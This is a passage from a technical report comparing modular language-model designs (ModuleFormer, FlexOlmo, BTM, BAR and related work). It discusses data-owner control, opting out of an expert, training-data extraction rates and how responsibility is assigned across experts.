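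Removing knowledge is easier to confine than correcting it. An owner can switch off the chemistry experts by changing which experts run, without editing their weights. To correct a formula, the owner has to edit a half such as U₁₇, which 511 other experts also use. Monet's experts are listed separately but share weights, much like the overlapping masks that Csordás and colleagues trained.

EMO's closest predecessor is a model that Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, also trained without subject labels. Its attention is divided into modules as well, which EMO's is not. Training minimises

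−H(m) + average of H(m | x),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. The first term rewards the router for using all modules equally over a batch, and the second rewards it for concentrating each token x on a few modules.

Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found it no better than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Its performance fell significantly when they kept fewer than 40 per cent of the experts, which they say agrees with the original results. Shen and colleagues had compared it only with dense models. The weak result may be because neither term in the formula links the tokens of one document, as EMO's pool rule does. A router that sent all commas to one module and all prepositions to another would therefore do well on both terms.

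To add knowledge to ModuleFormer, engineers insert new, untrained modules into each layer, freeze the old ones, and train only the new modules and the part of the router that selects them. An owner who added a language this way could not damage anyone else's weights. However, the new modules could still take over tokens that the old ones used to handle, so adding a Spanish module could make the model's English worse. To reduce this risk, Shen and colleagues penalise large weights in the new part of the router, which makes it less likely to choose the new modules.

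## FlexOlmo, a model whose experts belong to different data owners

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model whose experts can come from organisations that never show each other their data. A hospital and a newspaper, for example, would each train one expert on their own machines and share only the finished weights. In its July 2025 announcement, *Introducing FlexOlmo*, Ai2 tells contributors that they can decide when their data is active in the model, deactivate it at any time, and receive attribution when the model uses it. Each expert belongs to the owner of a dataset from the start, whereas EMO's groups of experts formed during training. An engineer who adds Spanish modules to ModuleFormer, by contrast, presumably works for whoever holds the rest of the model.

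### From separate models to separate experts

The design has three main ancestors. DEMix gave each domain of text its own expert inside one model. Branch-Train-Merge, or BTM, keeps whole models apart. It trains a complete copy of one starting model on each dataset, then averages the copies' predictions for the next word. A copy counts for more if it predicts the user's text well:

wᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(−Lⱼ/τ),

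where Lᵢ is copy i's prediction error on that text and τ sets how strongly the errors matter. With τ = 1 and errors of 1 and 2, the copies get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

BTM works well as a division among owners because each part is an entire model and exchanges only a list of word probabilities with the whole. But using it requires running several complete models, and the only way to combine the specialists is to average their finished predictions.

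Branch-Train-MiX, or BTX, combines the copies into one mixture-of-experts model. It uses their feed-forward blocks as experts, averages everything else, including attention, and then trains the result on all the datasets together. This joint training requires someone allowed to see everyone's data. According to Shi and colleagues, DEMix needs it too, and FlexOlmo was their attempt to avoid it.

### How a contributor trains an expert

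Each contributor starts from the same public model, a dense transformer with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. The contributor copies the feed-forward block in each layer, giving the layer two identical experts and a router to choose between them. The contributor then trains one expert and that expert's row of the router on 50 billion tokens of private data, while the other expert and the attention layers stay frozen.

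The router is a matrix with one row of 4,096 numbers for each expert, and expert i's score for a token x is rᵢ · x. Before training, the contributor runs 1,000 private documents through a separate embedding model, which turns each into a list of 4,096 numbers, and averages these lists to get the expert's starting row. When Shi and colleagues started the rows from random numbers instead, the trained rows were very similar, which made it harder to merge several experts.

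To assemble the model, an engineer puts all the experts side by side and stacks their rows:

W = [r_public; r₁; r₂; …; rₙ].

The assembled model can run without further training because each contributor's copy contains a frozen expert. In a test with three private experts, removing the step that trains each expert beside the frozen one lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8 and the mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3.

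The stacked rows have one weakness, which is that private experts never meet in training. The news row has only ever competed with the public row, so nothing has corrected the score it gives to algebra. Suppose that on a page of algebra the public expert scores 1.0, the mathematics expert 1.6 and the news expert 1.2. The news expert would then rank above the public one for no good reason. FlexOlmo therefore adds a negative bias bᵢ to each private expert, which beats the public expert only if

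rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_public · x.

With a bias of −0.5, the mathematics expert scores 1.1 and still comes first, while the news expert drops to 0.7. The bias also applies during training, where it is meant to fit each expert's boundary more tightly to its own data. The evidence that it helps is weak. Removing it lowered the average score by 0.9 points, but the tests had only 100 questions per task, and the score on a set of hard reasoning problems rose.

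In an optional last step, each contributor picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and whoever assembles the model trains the router's rows together on those documents. This raised the average score by about a point.

### An interface that nobody may change

The frozen public model is the interface, so a contributor can build against it without knowing who the other contributors are or how many there will be. This meets Parnas's aim of letting groups work without constant communication. But the interface is as wide as in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, since every expert reads from and writes to the whole residual stream in each of 32 layers. FlexOlmo makes this manageable by keeping the stream's format fixed.

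Even with freezing, the contents of the stream can change when the experts are combined. During training, the news expert in layer 20 receives only what attention, the public expert and its own earlier layers have added to the stream. In the assembled model, the mathematics and Reddit experts may have added to it as well. Shi and colleagues expect that experts which have each learned to work with the public model will also work with one another. This is plausible, but training doesn't check it.

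Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DistMoE*, found one way in which it can go wrong. They applied the procedure to models that answer questions about images, and wrote the output of a layer as

y = E_public(x) + Σ αᵢΔᵢ(x),

where αᵢ is expert i's routing weight and Δᵢ is the difference between its output and the public expert's. If two experts have equal weights but one's differences are typically longer, that one has more influence than the router gave it. In one model, the scale of these differences was 1.58 times as large for the most extreme expert as for the least.

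Singha and colleagues' remedy is for each owner to train a small linear adapter on its expert's output and readjust its own router, using its own data and some public data, so owners don't have to pool private data. This lowered the ratio to 1.02. Accuracy mostly improved by a point or two over their version of FlexOlmo, though one model's score rose from 75.0 to 80.5 on a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

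### What the combined model gained

For the main experiment, Shi and colleagues simulated seven closed datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. The same team prepared all of them, so the experiment tests the method but not whether real organisations would cooperate. With the public expert, the model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. It runs four experts on each token, which uses 20 billion parameters. These totals imply about 4 billion parameters per expert and 3 billion in the shared parts.

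The evaluation covered 31 tasks. The table shows some of the scores, with and without the optional router tuning.

| Test | Public model | Best private expert alone | FlexOlmo, untuned router | FlexOlmo, tuned router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 (mathematics) | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 (code) | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 (news) | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Poems | 47.8 | 67.5 (creative writing) | 60.1 | 62.2 |
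| MMLU | 55.9 | 56.5 (educational text) | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| Five generative tasks | 58.8 | 52.1 (educational text) | 53.2 | 59.8 |
| Average of all groups of tasks | 42.4 | 41.8 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 52.4 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41 per cent over the public model. The improvement calculated from its average scores is 24 per cent (52.4 against 42.4), or about 30 per cent for a smaller version with three private experts. About half of the 10-point gain comes from mathematics and code, which the public model could hardly do. FlexOlmo also beat the best earlier merging method, BTM, by a reported 10.1 per cent, which matches the average scores.

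An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data is the more demanding comparison, and the researchers made it with the smaller version. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. The ordinary model averaged 46.3 with the same training computation, which was enough to cover only half the data, and 51.5 with all the data and twice the computation. FlexOlmo achieved about three quarters of the gain that pooling all the data would have brought. That is a good result for contributors who cannot pool their data, although Ai2's description of the performance as "very close" is generous.

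The paper also describes the full model as matching or surpassing the specialised experts on benchmarks where they do well, but it falls short of them in mathematics, code and poems. Part of the shortfall in mathematics comes from the router tuning, which lowered the mathematics score by 3.6 points while raising the score on generative tasks by 6.6. The mathematics owner would have seen the model get worse at mathematics although nobody had changed its expert.

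### Taking an expert out

When a contributor opts out, an engineer deletes that contributor's expert and its row in the router. No other expert has trained on the contributor's data, so this completely removes the data's direct influence, which nobody can guarantee for a dense model. A faint trace could remain if the router was given its optional tuning, because the contributor's private data determined which public documents were used for that tuning.

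Removing an owner's data doesn't necessarily remove the ability it taught. Shi and colleagues tested opting out only with the news expert. News writing got worse, as they expected, and unrelated tasks hardly changed. But this was a weak test, because the public model had already scored 76.0 on news writing without any of the news data, so there was little to lose. Removing the mathematics expert would have been more informative, because it scored 15.8 on code when tested alone, compared with 1.1 for the public model and only 21.0 for the code expert. A software company that withdrew its code expert might therefore leave much of the model's programming ability behind in somebody else's mathematics expert. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar overlap in a dense model, where disabling the code neurons damaged its mathematics.

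Singha and colleagues removed each of their five private experts one at a time, which comes closer to a proper damage matrix. Each expert is named after the image dataset its owner held. The table shows how many points each removal changed the score on questions about photographs (GQA), science questions (ScienceQA), questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) and the test for invented objects (POPE).

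| Expert removed | GQA | ScienceQA | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | −0.8 | −0.7 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| GQA | −12.0 | +0.5 | −7.8 | −0.4 |
| OCR-VQA | +0.9 | −2.5 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Visual Genome | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| TextVQA | +0.3 | +1.4 | +2.5 | −2.0 |

Removing the TextVQA expert improved the model's reading of text in pictures, while removing the GQA expert lowered its score on that task by 7.8 points. The changes of about a point may be noise, but the 7.8-point loss is harder to dismiss. These models are small and differ from FlexOlmo in several ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that an expert's effects stay within the subject of its data.

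### Whether the weights give the data away

A contributor who hands over weights instead of documents may still reveal some of the documents, because language models memorise parts of their training text. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it write 256 more, ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90 per cent similar to the original, measured by how many characters would have to change to make the two match.

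| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not seen the data | 0.1% |
| Dense model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Model deliberately overfitted on a small dataset | 60% |

The last row shows that the attack can work. Ai2 emphasises the 0.7 per cent rate, but 1.6 per cent may be more relevant to whoever assembles the model, since they receive each expert separately and could attack it on its own. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on the data. Recovering 70 out of 10,000 documents would hardly matter for web pages about algebra but would be a serious breach for medical records.

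The researchers say these rates are probably an upper bound, because mathematics was their smallest dataset and the expert went through it about three times. But by their own statistics the Reddit dataset was smaller, with 9.9 billion tokens to the mathematics dataset's 20.3 billion, so 50 billion tokens of training would have repeated the Reddit data about five times. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any one document can affect the weights. They give no results for an expert trained that way, so how much this would reduce performance is unknown.

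The router row could leak information too. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the row starts as the average embedding of private documents, and argues that sharing it gives an attacker that average. Its alternative mixes in public documents:

e = (N × private average + m × public average) / (N + m),

where N and m are the numbers of private and public documents. An attacker who can work out the public average still can't recover the private one without knowing N. The criticism is somewhat overstated, since FlexOlmo's contributors go on training the row and the finished version is no longer the plain average. An average over 1,000 documents would also reveal their general subject more readily than the text of any one of them. With only a handful of documents, the risk would be greater.

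### Control, responsibility and understanding

Someone can own part of a model in at least three senses. They can control data, which means deciding whether a model may use what it learned from that data. They can be responsible for behaviour, which means answering for what the model does in some area and being able to correct it. They can also understand the mechanism well enough to explain how the part turns its inputs into outputs. This report has so far defined an owner as someone who has both responsibility and understanding, but FlexOlmo's contributors mainly get control of their data.

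Even that control depends on who runs the model. If a single host runs it and honours a contributor's request, the contributor can withdraw its expert or limit it to certain users. Once the weights are available for download, nobody can recall the copies. An owner can instead withhold its expert from the start. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) could use only six of FlexOlmo's seven private experts because the one for educational text isn't publicly available. The other six still worked with the public expert.

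Responsibility is harder to assign. Four experts contribute to each token in each of the 32 layers, so a 100-token answer involves 100 × 32 × 4 = 12,800 expert runs, probably from several owners. The router's weights could be a rough basis for the attribution promised to contributors, but the scale problem in DistMoE shows that a weight doesn't measure an expert's effect. The weights also wouldn't identify which expert introduced a mistake.

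Some behaviour may not come from any single expert. On MMLU, no private expert beat the public model by more than 0.6 points on its own, yet the combination beat it by 4.5. Shi and colleagues present such gains as synergy, but an unwanted ability could arise in the same way, for instance if one expert knew some dangerous chemistry and another was good at planning. Both owners could test their experts thoroughly beside the public model and find nothing. Only the organisation that assembles the model can catch this, and FlexOlmo's procedure doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so. With seven optional experts, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible models to check.

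A contributor knows what data went into its expert but little about how the expert works. Even the dataset's name can mislead an owner, because the Reddit expert is not good at casual writing. Tested alone, it scored 8.6 on poems, far below the public model's 47.8. To make the Reddit data, the researchers chose 151 communities with the help of MMLU questions and had another language model rewrite the posts as exam questions.

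*FlexMoRE* gives a rough idea of how much an owner would have to explain. Pirchert and colleagues subtracted the public expert's weights from each private expert's and kept only the most important patterns in the difference. The number of patterns kept is called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million numbers, while a rank-64 version needs about 524,000. The rank with the best average score was 16 for creative writing, 64 for news and 2,048 for mathematics.

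With its best choice of ranks, the compressed model scored 47.2 on average, against 45.5 for the full-sized experts, with less than a third of the parameters. The researchers chose the ranks by scores on the same benchmarks, which favours the compressed model, but it is still striking how little was lost. The owner of the news expert might have far less than 4 billion parameters to study. The owner would still have to work out what the remaining patterns do, and would also need to understand the public expert, because each compressed expert runs only on top of it.

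### Changing the parts that everyone shares

In practice, the frozen parts belong to Ai2, which trained the public model. If attention handles long documents badly, every contributor inherits the fault and none is allowed to fix it. Each can train its own expert to compensate, but a later fix to attention could make that compensation harmful.

Freezing attention and the other shared parts was also too strict for some kinds of training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, used a similar design, called BAR, to add skills to a model that could already follow instructions. They trained experts for mathematics, code, safety and tool use, which means calling other programs. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared parts frozen, and 46.4 when it could also change the layers that read and write tokens, because the function calls used new tokens.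 Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until the researchers unfroze attention too.

BAR therefore lets each expert's training change shared parts, then averages the versions of those parts when it merges the experts. It also trains the router on a sample of every domain's data. This design suits one company with several teams better than competitors that want to keep their data private, but it let the researchers test replacing an expert, which FlexOlmo's developers had not done.

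| Upgrade | Score in its own area | Changes in the other six areas |
|---|---|---|
| Code expert, newer data and reinforcement learning | 33.4 → 49.9 | −0.5 to +1.9 |
| Mathematics expert, added reinforcement learning | 43.2 → 56.2 | −0.5 to +1.1 |

This is the best evidence so far that a team can improve its own part of a language model without harming the others. The result is more notable because both upgrades probably changed the averaged attention that every expert uses. But the areas are broad, and an average can hide damage to a narrower skill.

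The chat score fell as experts were added, from 48.9 in the original model to 43.4 after the mathematics expert joined and 38.7 with all four new experts, although Morrison and colleagues say that new experts can be added without degrading existing domains. The scores for mathematics and code stayed fairly stable. However, the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5 when three of the five experts ran on each token instead of all five. Either the router often left out the mathematics expert, or that expert depends on the other experts to do mathematics well.

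The safety expert makes the question of responsibility more pressing. Adding it raised the model's score on safety tests from 74.9 to 94.0. A safety team could own and improve that expert, but if the developers released such a model openly, anyone could delete the expert as easily as a newspaper can withdraw its articles. Even without the expert, the score was well above the original model's 51.3. This suggests that the ordinary instruction data mixed into every expert's training also made the model safer, so the safety team would own only part of the model's safety.

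Contributors have no good way yet to move to a better public model. Morrison and colleagues list this as a limitation of BAR, where upgrading the anchor means retraining every expert. FlexOlmo's experts depend on their public model in much the same way. To upgrade, seven owners would each have to train on another 50 billion tokens, or 350 billion in total, and until they had all finished, the old and new experts could not safely be combined in one model. An owner that had since deleted its data, perhaps because a licence had expired, could not retrain, so its expert would work only with the old public model.
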